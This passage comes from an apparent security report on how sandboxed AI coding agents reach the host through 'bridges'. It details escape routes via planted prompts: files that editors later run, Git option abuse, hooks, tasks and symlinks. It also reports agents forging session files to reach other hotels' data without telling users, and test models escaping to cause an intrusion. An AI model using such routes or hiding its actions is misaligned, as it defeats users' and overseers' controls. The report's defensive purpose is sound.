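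The three vendors received nearly the same report and responded differently. Cursor rated it high severity and shipped a fix, and the test stopped working on the next build. OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was unintended but said it depended on the user's configuration. It paid for the report, classed it as informational and declined to issue a CVE number. The Gemini CLI team replied that its documentation already explained the risk.

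OpenAI reasoned that its network proxy denies access to a socket unless the active profile explicitly allows it. Lisichkin's command turned on network access but didn't name any socket. OpenAI was describing its "current" permissions, so it may have added the rule after the test.

Cursor's users also had to turn on network access, so the vendors disagreed less about the facts than about who is responsible for what an optional setting does. Cursor's answer seems better. Gemini CLI's documentation helps only users who read it, and someone who turns on network access so that an agent can download a library has no reason to expect the setting to expose the home folder too.

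The simplest fix is to keep the Docker socket closed unless the user asks for it. AkitaOnRails changed AI-Jail, a small sandboxing tool for coding agents, to do this and to show a warning when it opens the socket. That protects people who don't need Docker but leaves those who do as exposed as before. Lisichkin recommends stronger isolation, such as gVisor or a real container, along with human approval. The isolation would fail in the same way if the operator passed the host's Docker socket into it.

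### Files that a host program later runs

An ordinary bridge receives a request and acts on it. The agent can get the same result without making any request:

1. The agent writes a file in the project folder, as its sandbox permits.
2. A program outside the sandbox reads the file as part of its normal work.
3. The file contains a command, or is itself a program, and the host program runs it with the user's permissions.

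The host program is then an indirect bridge. The model controls what the program does on the host through the file's contents, as it would through a function's arguments. The model never calls the program, so the program appears in no tool schema. Any approval prompt will be about writing the file, because a different program uses the file later. The nightly job that ran scripts from `outbox` in the ten-folder example was an indirect bridge.

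Cursor comes with a Python extension that runs outside the sandbox. Python projects often keep their own copy of the language and its libraries in a folder called a virtual environment. When someone opens a project, the extension looks for these environments and runs the Python program in each to find out its version. *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it* (Lisichkin, 2026) explains that the agent is allowed to write files in these environments. A steered agent could replace the Python program with another one, which the extension would then run outside the sandbox.

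Blocking writes to folders with the usual names, such as `.venv`, would not have helped, because the extension recognizes an environment by the files in it and ignores the folder's name. Lisichkin confirmed this with replacement programs that recorded what had started them. Two of them, in folders called `data_cache` and `build_output`, recorded Cursor's extension process. The proposed repair is either to turn off the automatic search or to stop sandboxed code from creating the files that make up an environment. The second option would also stop the agent from setting up a Python project normally.

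A second indirect bridge in Cursor was its Git extension. Git, which most developers use to track changes to code, can run a helper program named in a project's Git settings. Cursor therefore blocked the agent from writing to `.git/config`, where those settings usually are. But Git can keep its data in a folder with any name (Cohen, 2026, *Git directories do not have to be called .git*), and the block covered only the usual one. When a new repository appeared, the extension automatically ran Git on it, and Git ran the helper.

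The test program opened the Mac's calculator. The same command had failed inside the sandbox in earlier tests, so its success was good evidence that it had run outside. Cohen suggests protecting whatever Git treats as settings, turning off helpers while the extension inspects a new repository, and asking the user before trusting it.

In the third case, Cursor accepted hook settings in Claude Code's format so that teams could use both products. A sandboxed agent could write such a settings file, and at the end of its turn Cursor ran the command in it on the host without asking. Cohen (2026), in *The hook was already in the workspace*, attributes the flaw (CVE-2026-48124, score 8.5) to Cursor treating another product's format as harmless project data. Cohen proposes an approval prompt showing the command and its source file or, better, running hooks in the same sandbox as the agent's other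 commands.

According to the public CVE text, as Rapid7 reproduces it, the file could come from an agent or a malicious workspace. In the second case, the attacker is whoever wrote the project, and nobody has to steer a model. Check Point Research found a similar fault outside the four products Pillar tested. In Claude Code, commands from an untrusted repository's settings ran in the background while the session looked normal.

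Antigravity's agent had an indirect way around the sandbox that took longer to work. The editor is based on Visual Studio Code, which can run a task whenever someone opens a project. Lisichkin (2026) found in *A time bomb in .vscode* that Antigravity blocked the agent from writing several sensitive settings files but not the one that defines tasks. The agent could also change the setting that decides whether such tasks need permission. A harmful task would run outside the sandbox when the user next opened the project, perhaps long after the agent's session had ended.

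Adding the task file to the denylist would close this route, but Antigravity already had a denylist, and it was incomplete. An allowlist of files the agent may write would be safer. Lisichkin thinks even an allowlist wouldn't address the main problem, because it controls only what the agent writes, and the danger comes from what the editor does with those files. On this view, the editor should stop automatically running settings written by an agent.

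That is right for hooks and tasks, but it can't cover everything, because a coding agent's main product is code that someone will run. A developer who runs the agent's tests on the host gives that code the developer's own permissions. Unlike a file that the editor picks up by itself, though, the tests run only when the developer decides to run them, and the developer can do that in a sandbox.

Treating an agent's files differently also requires knowing which files the agent wrote. macOS, for example, marks files that a sandboxed program creates, and Launch Services, the system service that opens applications, won't run the marked files. Pillar's other Antigravity finding was a way around this mark.

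### Google's two downgrades

Antigravity's sandbox profile permitted everything except the operations it listed. It let the agent reach Launch Services, which starts applications outside the sandbox. A mark on the agent's files should have prevented this, but some file systems can't store the mark, and the profile let the agent attach one. Apple had patched a similar escape in July 2023. *Escaping Antigravity's Allow-Default Seatbelt* (Lisichkin, 2026) reports that the patch didn't help because the profile had never restricted the operations involved. The fix is to start from a profile that forbids everything, which takes longer to write and tends to break things at first.

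Google accepted this report and the one about the task file as valid and praised their quality, but lowered the severity of both because it judged the flaws difficult to exploit. An attacker would have to trick the user, or the user would have to trust a repository containing hidden instructions. The Next Web reports that Google did not patch either flaw.

The downgrade is easier to defend for the sandbox profile. That escape worked only if the user had switched off Secure Mode (Antigravity's strictest setting, on by default) and let the agent run every command without approval. Lisichkin replies that people choose automatic approval once they tire of clicking, and that those who also turn on the sandbox do so to stop worrying. This is plausible, though Pillar has no figures for how many people use both settings.

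The downgrade is harder to defend for the task file. That route bypassed Secure Mode itself, and the only other condition was that the user reopen the project, which most people do anyway. Google stressed that the attack needed a repository with hidden instructions, but Cursor's hook flaw needed one too and scored 8.5. Google is right that an attack would often fail, though coding agents routinely read unfamiliar repositories.

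### Commands and tools that skipped the sandbox

Codex had a list of commands, treated as harmless, that ran outside the sandbox with the user's full permissions and without approval. One of them was `git show`, which normally displays a past change. Fogel (2026), in *GitPwned*, found that one of its options writes the output to a file and another controls what the output contains. An agent steered by an attacker could use these options to change the project's Git settings so that the next ordinary Git command, perhaps typed by the developer, would run a program of the attacker's choice. No other check applied, because the approval prompt and the sandbox both depended on the list.

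Pillar reported the flaw on 7 January 2026 through Bugcrowd, which handles such reports. Bugcrowd's staff couldn't reproduce it at first because the model refused to follow the planted instruction. After Pillar sent a video of a successful attempt, OpenAI confirmed a score of 8.6 and fixed the flaw in version 0.95.0 on 4 February. Fogel argues that a refusal doesn't count as a security control, because the same model might refuse nine times and comply on the tenth. Those numbers are illustrative, as Pillar didn't publish a measured rate. The refusals show that the attack was unreliable, which matters for judging how likely it was, but they don't show whether Codex would have stopped it once the model complied.

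Fogel's suggested repairs include refusing the dangerous options, taking Git off the list, and overriding the harmful setting each time Git runs. The first is itself a denylist, and Fogel concedes that someone would have to examine every option Git has. The second is more reliable, but the user then has to approve many harmless commands.

This was Codex's second such flaw since September 2025. In the first, Codex used a working directory supplied by the model to determine where the agent could write, so the model could set the limits of its own sandbox. OpenClaude's function argument for switching off the sandbox had the same basic fault.

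Pillar had earlier found a related problem in Antigravity's tool for finding files by name. Antigravity passed the model's search pattern to a separate program, which read any pattern beginning with a hyphen as an option. One of that program's options runs another program on each file found. *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity* (Lisichkin, 2026) traces the problem to Antigravity's failure to check that the pattern was really a pattern, or to put the standard separator before it, which marks the end of the options.

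Secure Mode did not contain the damage, although it is supposed to run every command in the sandbox. Antigravity classed the search as a built-in tool rather than a shell command, so the search ran before Secure Mode's checks. The test succeeded with Secure Mode on and automatic execution off. The tool was on the model's list, but the tool's schema described only a file search and did not indicate that it could start programs.

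Google received this report on 7 January, fixed the flaw by 28 February and paid a bounty in March. CyberScoop also reported the patch. This attack depended on prompt injection too, so the need for prompt injection doesn't by itself explain why Google left the flaws in the two later reports unpatched. The search tool needed only a small correction to one argument, while fixing the other two flaws would have required a new sandbox profile and a change to how the editor handles its settings.

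### AutoJack and the meaning of "localhost"

A local service often accepts requests only from "localhost", the name a computer uses for itself, on the assumption that a program on the same machine belongs to the same user. In June 2026, Microsoft showed how a browsing agent can break this assumption, in an attack it named AutoJack.

The target was AutoGen Studio, a Microsoft research prototype for building and trying out groups of agents. It had a local endpoint for starting MCP servers, which an AI application often runs as programs on the same computer. Three faults combined:

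1. The endpoint checked only the origin of a request, meaning the site the request claimed to come from, and accepted any from localhost. An agent that browses the web is also a program on that machine.
2. AutoGen Studio's login check skipped the MCP addresses, because its designers expected the endpoint to do its own check. The endpoint had none, so it stayed open even when the user had turned on login for the rest of the application.
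3. The endpoint took the command for starting the MCP server from the request's web address and ran it without checking that it was an MCP server at all.

Microsoft tested this with a small agent that summarizes web pages. The testers gave it the address of a page they had prepared, and a script in the page connected to the endpoint, which opened the calculator. The attack only required the model to open the page, as the user had asked. It would have worked even on a model that resisted every prompt injection and never chose a harmful tool.

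Microsoft's account of the first fault doesn't explain how a page from an outside site passed the origin check. A browser normally reports the site a page came from, wherever the browser is running, so the page should have failed. Microsoft writes only that anything the agent's browser loads takes on the identity of localhost. The fault is easier to explain for agents that can run code, which Microsoft also includes, because a program that isn't a browser can report any origin.

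The repair addressed the second and third faults. The endpoint no longer reads the command from the address. Instead, a separate request stores the command on the server under a random identifier, and the endpoint rejects any identifier that isn't stored there. MCP requests now also go through the normal login check. Microsoft doesn't mention a change to the origin check, and users can still run AutoGen Studio with no login, so Microsoft's advice to keep the program in an isolated environment still matters. Microsoft also recommends running the browsing agent under a different user account, or in a container or virtual machine, so that it doesn't share the developer's identity.

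The flaw affected no released package, because the MCP endpoint existed only in the development version on GitHub. Only people who had built the program from that version before the repair were exposed. Microsoft examined the current package, 0.4.2.2, and didn't find the endpoint. According to another passage in the same account, the released version had the faulty exception in its login check, which doesn't fit with that search. Even if the released version did have the exception, it had no MCP endpoint to attack.

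### The Comet dispute

A dispute over Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, also concerned starting an MCP server. Browsers normally keep web pages and extensions from running programs on the computer. In November 2025 the browser-security company SquareX reported that Comet had an interface that let its built-in extensions run them. SquareX's *Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands* says that Comet installs two such extensions, one for analytics and one that carries out the agent's actions, and that both are hidden from the list of extensions and can't be disabled by users.

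In a demonstration, SquareX replaced the analytics extension with a malicious one that had the same identifier. The replacement inserted a script into a page on Perplexity's website. The page then passed a command to the agent extension, which used the interface to run ransomware. According to SquareX, the user never gave permission.

Perplexity rejected the report. It said that the demonstration worked only if a person turned on developer mode and installed the malicious extension by hand, and that Comet asks for the user's consent before it sets up a local MCP server.

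SquareX showed what the interface could do once a request reached it, and a browser that can start any program on the computer gives a request a powerful way out of the sandbox. Perplexity objected to how SquareX got the request there. Someone who can install a false extension already has a good deal of control over the computer, so the demonstration provides little evidence about the risk from an ordinary web page.

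SquareX's demonstration therefore fits the pattern only partly. It involved a trusted function outside the browser's isolation that few users knew about, and that function relied on an extension's identity much as AutoGen Studio relied on localhost. But nobody steered the model, and the attack didn't start from anything the agent had read. To fit fully, it would have had to start from text in a page or a flaw in Perplexity's website.

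### The testers' interests and targets

Pillar and SquareX both sell products for the problems they describe. Pillar's report on the seven findings includes a section on its own software, which records what an agent writes and which program then runs it. SquareX's page ends with an advertisement for its browser extension.

In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models in an internal hacking test had escaped through a flaw in the package-installation service, their only network route, and had then caused the intrusion that Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) had reported days earlier. Two days after OpenAI's statement, Karliner (2026), in *Our Week of Sandbox Escapes Had Seven Real World Examples*, called this the eighth example and suggested that a product like Pillar's could have prevented it. OpenAI's models exploited a flaw, whereas in most of Pillar's own cases the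 editor extensions and Docker worked as their makers intended. Karliner also counts "over 9 vendor-confirmed vulnerabilities", although OpenAI declined to give one of the nine a CVE number and the Gemini CLI team said that another wasn't a bug.

Commercial interest gives more reason to doubt the claims about scale and urgency than the findings. Cursor and OpenAI together fixed five of the nine cases, and Google accepted two more as valid. Those companies had no reason to confirm faults that didn't exist. Microsoft's account of AutoJack also promotes a long list of its security products, but the fault was in Microsoft's own software. The Comet finding has the weakest support, because the vendor disputed it.

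The results support only limited conclusions about other agents, because Pillar chose well-known products and ran most of its demonstrations on Macs. Four of the nine cases involve Cursor, but this doesn't show that Cursor is the least safe of the four products, because Pillar doesn't say how much time it spent on each one or how many attempts failed. Without those numbers, readers can't calculate how common such bridges are.

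Most of Pillar's demonstrations also began with a person typing the instructions to the agent. Pillar says hidden text in a project would work as well, and its Codex test used instructions planted in outside documentation. The other tests show that the agent could reach the host, but they don't measure how often a model would follow planted instructions to do so.

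## What code audits and experiments show

Pillar's nine cases can't be turned into a rate because Pillar didn't publish how many attempts failed. Audits and experiments can give rates, since an auditor can choose a sample of programs before looking for faults and an experimenter can repeat the same test hundreds of times. Most of this work is about tool authorization, or whether anything checks a model's calls, and many of the agents studied had no sandbox. The results apply to sandboxed agents to the extent that their tools act outside the sandbox.

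### Offering a tool and authorizing a call

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) separates two controls that developers often confuse. Capability gating determines which tools the model can call. ("Capability" here means an available tool, not Hardy's unforgeable ticket.) Per-call authorization, the kind of check Quarkslab added to its medical assistant, determines whether to allow each call based on its argument values, the user and the session. A tool schema can't replace per-call authorization because it can reject an account number in the wrong format, but can't determine whether a correctly formatted number belongs to the merchant or to a thief.

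Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of three agent toolkits to see whether anything checked the argument values against a policy before a tool ran:

- LangChain and its companion LangGraph look up the tool by name, usually check the form of the arguments, and run it. Developers can attach functions that observe the call, but by default these can't veto it.
- LlamaIndex also looks up the name and passes on the model's arguments. A person approves the call only if the tool's author wrote that step.
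- The Stripe Agent Toolkit connects agents to the payment company Stripe. A developer can limit the permitted actions and the powers of the access key, but within those limits the toolkit forwards whatever amount, customer or redirect address the model supplies.

All three had capability gating, and none had per-call authorization by default. Developers can add it, but the audit doesn't show how many do. The audit also didn't cover any checks Stripe may run on its own servers.

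The missing check matters only if models make unauthorized calls. In a related test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic planted instructions that presented a forbidden action as part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action at an average rate of 0.603, and the 15 flagship models at 0.189. The test system blocked these attempts before they could do harm. Individual models varied widely, from GPT-4o mini, which tried every time, to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which never did. There is no confidence interval for the difference between the groups.

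Attempt rates also depend on how the planted instruction is worded and which calls are counted. In a separate comparison, Mistral Large attempted the forbidden action 2.7 percent of the time when the instruction was crude and 45.9 percent when it seemed to serve the task. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, ran 14,294 trials in which 29 hosted models could delete a protected folder. The average rate was 1.21 percent counting only calls that named the folder, 12.9 percent after adding calls to delete a folder that contained it, and 20.2 percent counting every deletion call. Leong fixed the first counting rule before collecting the data and chose the second afterwards. A low attempt rate is therefore a poor reason to leave out a check.

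Mellafe Zuvic's own check, ScopeGate, sits between the model and the tools and has five stages:

1. The policy must list the tool.
2. Any restricted argument must have a value on the operator's allowlist.
3. A payment must be a finite number between zero and a ceiling.
4. Where a repeated call could do harm, the call needs a key that protects against repeats.
5. ScopeGate refuses any call that fails a stage or causes an error.

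The operator writes the policy, and no part of it may come from the model's output. Otherwise an injected instruction could lead the model to add the attacker's account to the allowlist and then pay it.

In the basic test, LangChain's normal code changed a merchant's payout account to the attacker's, and ScopeGate refused the identical call. ScopeGate also refused all 48 prepared variants. Those variants had exposed a flaw in an earlier version, which accepted the special value "not a number" as a payment. Another model, GLM-5.2, then made 40 attempts to get past ScopeGate, seeing the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate refused all 29 unauthorized calls and allowed the two legitimate ones. The other nine were malformed.

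Forty attempts is a small number, and the payments were simulated. The result is still believable because the check is simple. It compares an account with a list, which a persuasive story can't change. Maintaining that list is harder when an agent has to pay people nobody has approved in advance.

This experiment tested only tool authorization and involved no sandbox boundary. But Semantic Kernel's download function had the same gap, with a path instead of an account.

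### Taking the argument away

A developer can sometimes remove the dangerous argument instead of checking it, as Quarkslab did with its patient number. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, tested this with database tools for hotels. Their test user could access three hotels but was working on only one. The tools came in three versions:

- The model supplied a hotel number, and the server checked that the user had access to that hotel.
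- The tool had no hotel argument, and the server took the hotel from the session.
- The model supplied the number as before, but also had an instruction never to fetch another hotel's data.

The most revealing request was an ordinary one, to compare the current hotel's figures with another's. Nothing in it looked like an attack.

| Version of the tool | Trials | Tool returned another hotel's data | Agent got the data by changing the session |
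| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hotel argument with access check | 41 | 26 | 0 |
| No hotel argument | 56 | 0 | 12 |
| Hotel argument with added instruction | 33 | 0 | 0 |

In the first version, the server fulfilled every out-of-scope request it received. The other 15 trials leaked nothing because the models, three versions of GPT-5.6, sent no such requests. The access check worked as designed but was too broad, because it tested whether the user could ever see a hotel, not whether the task concerned that hotel.

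The added instruction also prevented every leak, but that result depends on the models tested, which were only Claude and GPT-5.6. Zero leaks in 33 trials is also compatible with a true leak rate of up to 10 percent. Leong found that a model's caution can depend heavily on phrasing. GPT-5.5 never deleted files when the planted text used alarming override language, but deleted them in 84 percent of trials when the text read like routine maintenance. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) proposes using tool descriptions as a further defence. Better descriptions may prevent some bad calls, but the model still decides how to act on those descriptions.

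The 12 leaks in the second version came through the user's session, which the test kept in an ordinary file, rather than through the tool's arguments. Some agents had a shell, and eleven Gemini agents and one GPT agent changed the active hotel by editing the session file or creating a new one, then called the tool again. None of them told the user. As in Cursor's indirect bridges, a trusted program was acting on a file the agent could write to, although these agents weren't in a sandbox.

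Baig and colleagues first looked for calls that used an unfamiliar session file, which caught only five of the 12 agents. The other seven had edited the file they were given. In the real hotel system, the user's access comes from a digitally signed token, and the server refused every altered token in their tests. Removing an argument therefore works only if the agent can't change the value's new source.

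They also tested whether having a shell explained the forgeries. Claude forged nothing in 15 trials with a shell and 15 without. An agent needs some way to write the file to forge it, but models vary in whether they use that access. A developer can control an agent's access more reliably than its behavior.

Finally, they checked the source code of the real server for ways around the restriction. All its database queries are meant to pass through one module, which adds the user's limits. The database connection accepts only queries built by that module and raises an error if a tool sends plain text. An automatic search of the program's structure found that every tool using the database went through the module. This is complete mediation within a single program, which OpenClaw's separate policy checks lacked.

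The search covers one version of the code, and the people who ran it also built the system. If a tool got around the module, the database would not stop it from reading every hotel's data. Baig and colleagues consider limits enforced by the database stronger, but the deployed system didn't use them. Their work is about authorization, but a reviewer could run the same kind of search on functions that write to a host, to see whether each one goes through the same path check.

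### A gate around file deletion

Leong's tests of defences come closer to sandbox bridges, because the tool deletes files. Leong tested two defences, both outside the model. One signs each stored memory record with a secret key and discards any record without a valid signature before the model can read it. The other blocks any call to a dangerous tool unless the runtime holds a valid token for that call.

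Leong tested both defenses together on four models against three routes of attack, with 150 trials of each combination. None of the 1,800 attack trials ended in a deletion, while 599 of 600 legitimate deletions went through. When the signature check discards an attacker's record, the model never sees the instruction, so the result mainly confirms that the code worked as written.

The signature check doesn't help if a trusted program signs the attacker's text, as an importer that signs every incoming document would. In a test of this case, the four models attempted the forbidden action in 62 to 100 percent of trials. The gate stopped every attempt by GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 nano. For GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, the gate didn't cover the requested action, so it reached the tool without passing through the gate in 38 and 100 percent of trials, respectively.

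A later experiment used GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with a real folder tree. Of its 1,350 trials, 750 tested forged, altered, expired, reused or unsigned records, and the signature check rejected them all. In the other 600, the model could call a deletion tool, sometimes with a token limited to one folder. The tool never deleted anything outside that folder.

Leong compared two ways of checking paths when the permitted folder contained a symbolic link that led out of it. One compared only the text of the path with the permitted folder, and the other followed links first. The models tried 34 times to delete something through the link. The check that followed links refused every attempt. The text comparison would have approved them all, and a tool that relied on it would have deleted something outside the folder in 28 of 36 trials. This finding applies directly to bridges that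 copy, change or delete files on a host.

Neither check helped inside the permitted folder, where the deletion the attacker requested went through in 31 of 42 trials. The token allowed that deletion, and nothing in the call showed that the user hadn't wanted it. Permitting access only to a smaller folder, or to one whose files are easy to restore, would limit the damage.

The test program's own tool for listing files passed the model's path to the operating system without checking it. That didn't affect the deletion results, but it shows how easily a developer can guard one function and leave another open.

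Leong published this work in August 2026 and rewrote it in October, withdrawing several claims, including that models recognized forged instructions and obeyed them anyway. The new version still includes the results for the two defences together, but the code and data aren't public and nobody has independently repeated the experiments.

### How many MCP servers can do too much

An MCP server on the user's computer normally runs with the user's own file permissions, so it is a bridge across the sandbox boundary if a sandboxed agent can call it. Surveys of MCP servers are therefore the nearest thing to a count of these bridges, although the calling agent wasn't sandboxed in them.

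*We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) examined the code of 2,562 MCP applications from one online marketplace. It found network functions in 1,438 of them (56 percent), system functions in 1,237 (48 percent) and file functions in 613 (24 percent). These figures show what the servers can do but not whether they need to do it. A server for managing files, for example, needs file functions.

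Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, tried to measure the excess. For a tool *t*, they write Reach(*t*) for all the file effects that an attacker can cause by influencing its arguments, and *B*(*t*) for the effects that its description and setup justify. The tool has too much power if

Reach(*t*) ⊄ *B*(*t*),

that is, if at least one reachable effect has no justification. This is reachable authority for a single tool, limited to files. The hard part is *B*, because developers rarely write down which files a tool should touch. Their system works as follows:

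1. A language model finds tools whose arguments lead to file operations.
2. It proposes a set of permitted folders, based on the tool's description, schema and launch settings, and the system adds any others the code needs to run.
3. The system puts a fake password file outside those folders.
4. It runs the server without a sandbox and tries to make the tool return the fake password.
5. It runs the server in a sandbox limited to the permitted folders, makes a normal call, and repeats the attack.

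Huang and colleagues confirmed 150 cases. They counted a case as confirmed if the attack worked without the sandbox but failed inside it, and the normal call still worked inside it. In 144 cases, a plain file path was enough for the attack, without a specially prepared document. In 38, the code had a check that didn't work.

The 150 cases don't give a rate, because only 7,222 of the 21,097 servers in the catalogue reached the measurement stage, and the system then tested only the likeliest candidates. It also counted tools rather than servers. The study found that 787 of 4,806 classified servers, or 16.4 percent, could use files although file handling wasn't their stated purpose. Huang and colleagues treat this as a rough signal, since many servers have an innocent reason to save a setting or a log.

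The sandbox stopped all 150 attacks because a case was counted only if the sandbox stopped the attack. The result shows that narrow limits on an MCP server can work, but not that they always will. Nobody checked the inferred folder limits against a developer's intentions, so some of the "excess" access may have been legitimate.

Two of the faults were in Anthropic's own MCP server for Git. Its `git_add` tool accepted files from outside the project, and another tool could then display their contents. Anthropic fixed this by having the tool call Git's own command, which rejects such files. The `git_init` tool could turn any writable folder into a Git project, which gave the other tools access to the files in it. Anthropic removed that tool.

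In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) looked for MCP servers that anyone on the internet could reach. Padilla confirmed 640 in July 2026 and actively tested 414, of which 91.8 percent lacked OAuth, a common standard for granting access. Across the confirmed servers, 687 tools offered shell commands without access controls. These results concern a different risk, that of strangers connecting to a server, which they can do without a model or a sandbox. Of the servers confirmed in one round, 41.6 percent had disappeared three days later.

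*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) started from 119 CVE records and found that only 24 described MCP vulnerabilities, because "MCP" has other meanings. Most of the 24 involved command injection, path traversal or running an attacker's code. This count, like the number of OpenClaw advisories, depends on where people looked for vulnerabilities.

### Tracing an argument to a dangerous operation

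A static analyser examines a program's code without running it. To find dangerous tools, it treats the arguments the model controls as untrusted and follows them from function to function. If an argument reaches an operation such as running a command or opening a file, and the analyser finds no adequate check on the way, it reports a possible fault.

General analysers often fail to identify the tool functions where their analysis should start. Hou, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Unsafe by Flow*, examined 100 MCP projects in Python and 100 in JavaScript or TypeScript. In 54 of the Python projects, tools were declared in the simplest way, directly above each function. Only 30 of the JavaScript and TypeScript projects used the equivalent form, while 44 sent every call through a general handler that picked the function by name. An analyser that recognizes only direct declarations would miss the tools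 called through such a handler. Hou and colleagues built one that recognizes many more forms and also follows data from outside sources back into the results that the model reads.

An analyser also has to judge whether a check is good enough. *Agent Audit* (2026) gives a possible fault in a tool function a starting confidence of 0.90, compared with 0.55 in an ordinary function. If it finds a check, it multiplies the confidence by 0.20, which reduces 0.90 to 0.18. The checks it accepts include a test of the argument's type. Such a test can show that a path is text but not where it leads, so a real fault could get a low score.

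The larger studies give some idea of how reliable such tools are:

| Study | Code scanned | Findings | Evidence about errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hou and colleagues | 15,452 server projects | 118 unsafe paths in 87 servers, confirmed by hand | Found 30 of 32 known cases; 337 of 424 flagged servers had no confirmed path |
| Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VIPER-MCP* | 39,884 server projects | 106 new flaws, confirmed with test attacks | Missed 10 of 130 vulnerable servers; no false alarms on 130 clean ones |
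| Huang and colleagues | 4,292 servers | 2,818 flagged | 7 false alarms and 1 miss in 297 labelled findings about faulty path checks |
| Cui (2026), in *Beyond Predefined Sinks* | 67 agent projects | 23,866 sensitive operations | No overall error rate |

Sun and colleagues' miss rate of 7.7 percent is probably too low. Their own system had discovered 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers in the test. The ten misses involved types of flaw it doesn't check for, so they were probably all among the other 63. If so, the system missed about 16 percent of the independently discovered flaws. Two rival scanners missed 64 and 73 percent of the same servers. One judged tools mainly by their descriptions, which don't show what the code does with an argument. The other probed running servers without using the code as a guide.

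Sun and colleagues also had an AI agent make each harmful call, which was often difficult. The model sometimes corrected a strange argument or made it harmless before sending it. In the two cases they describe in detail, these changes delayed the attack, but the system succeeded after five and eight rounds of rewording.

For sandbox bridges, the biggest limitation of these audits is that they don't count a tool as flawed if it is meant to be powerful, such as one whose purpose is to run any command. They would therefore pass a shell tool that runs on the host and is open to a sandboxed agent, although it makes the sandbox nearly useless. A scanner that lists what each tool can do is more helpful here. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) gives the example of a finance tool that reads local reports. The paper's scanner marks the file access as high risk and recommends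 restricting which folder the server can access.

Listing each tool's powers has the opposite problem, because most dangerous operations aren't vulnerabilities. Cui gives the example of three tools that contain the same command-running operation. The first passes the model's argument to it, the second replaces the argument with a fixed value, and the third checks the argument against an allowlist. Only the first is clearly worrying, but a search for the operation would report all three.

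Cui's analyser found 23,866 sensitive operations. It connected 41 percent of them to a source of input and found a possible safeguard for 13 percent. Some of the other 87 percent may still be safe, because the model may have no way to reach them and the analyser can't detect protections added during installation. Cui also reproduced 22 cases. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting disclosure, and safeguards stopped the other 20. These cases came from an earlier pilot group of 13 projects, so they can't be used to estimate how many of the 23,866 operations are dangerous.

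Source code often doesn't show whether a tool will run inside a sandbox or on the host, because that depends on how someone sets it up. An analyser can trace a tool's argument to a file operation, but a person may still have to work out whether the files are the sandbox's or the host's.

### Counting reports on coding agents

Ashkenazi and Tsukerman's *Bad Vibes*, presented at the Black Hat Asia conference in 2026, covered 26 reports of command injection across 16 coding products, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI. Seven of the reports had received or reserved CVE numbers. Many coding agents have a list of commands they run without asking the user, and the reports described ways to get a forbidden command past that list.

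Gemini CLI shows why this check is hard to write. On Windows, a bug made it start the wrong shell, and it fell back on comparing the beginning of each command line with the list. After Google's first fix, it split each line into commands and checked each one. But PowerShell, the shell it was now checking, can also run code through programming features that don't count as commands, so the check missed them. Requiring approval for any line the checker doesn't fully recognize would be safer.

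These reports are mainly about authorization, but many also involve sandboxes. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman note that commands on the approved list usually run outside the sandbox, so a flaw in the list also allows an escape in most cases. They don't say how many of the 26 reports this applies to.

The figure of 26 excludes 43 reports about file access (the product figures add up to 42) and 13 about sandbox escapes. It also doesn't show how many tests failed, how many users had the affected settings, or whether anyone used the flaws in an attack. The researchers assumed that the attacker already controlled the model, so the count doesn't reflect how hard it is to gain that control. They conclude that a coding agent with few CVEs probably doesn't have fewer vulnerabilities, which is plausible because only seven of the 26 reports led to a CVE.

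The 13 sandbox escapes, found in five products, are the most relevant to bridges. Some came from errors in the sandbox's own rules. The UK AI Security Institute's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reports that advanced models can reliably break out of containers with common configuration mistakes when told to try. Others among the 13 needed a trusted function outside the sandbox. In several products, code in the sandbox could create a symbolic link to a protected location but couldn't write through it. The agent's file tool couldn't create links, but it ran on the host and followed existing ones, so it could write to the protected location.

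The file tools tried to find a path's real destination before writing. If the destination didn't exist yet, the lookup failed, and most of the agents then used the original path. This made it possible to create new files anywhere the host tool could write. A tool can avoid this by refusing the write when the lookup fails, or by resolving the folder that will hold the new file and checking that the folder is permitted.

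## How to audit what an agent can reach

A team can use nine steps to work out what an agent can reach, and most of them need only the agent's source code, its settings and a test machine.

Official guidance covers parts of this. The Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. One of the partners, CISA (2026), announced it on 1 May. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) published *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* the same month. Both documents recommend practices but give no figures on how well those practices work.

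The example is an invented agent that prepares sales reports. Its program runs on an office server under an account called `reports`, and sales staff ask it for reports by chat. The code the model writes runs in a container with no network access. The container's working folder is also visible on the server.

### 1. List the tools the model receives

The list of tools an agent can call should come from the running program, because documentation shows only what someone meant to offer. A team can get the list by recording a request to the model and reading the tool schemas in it. The list can vary with the user, settings and plugins, so one session of each kind is worth recording, including one started by another agent.

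In the example, the documentation describes seven tools, but the recorded request contains eight. The extra one is `restore_backup`, which a developer added for maintenance and forgot to remove.

A large company may first have to find its agents. Microsoft's guide to running OpenClaw starts with a search of process records, which shows the machines OpenClaw runs on and the accounts it uses. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend keeping a register of approved agents and regularly comparing it with the agents that are running.

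This step catches tools exposed by accident, like Semantic Kernel's download function. It misses tools that load later in a session and anything that acts on the host without being a tool.

### 2. Record where each tool runs, whose credentials it uses and what the model fills in

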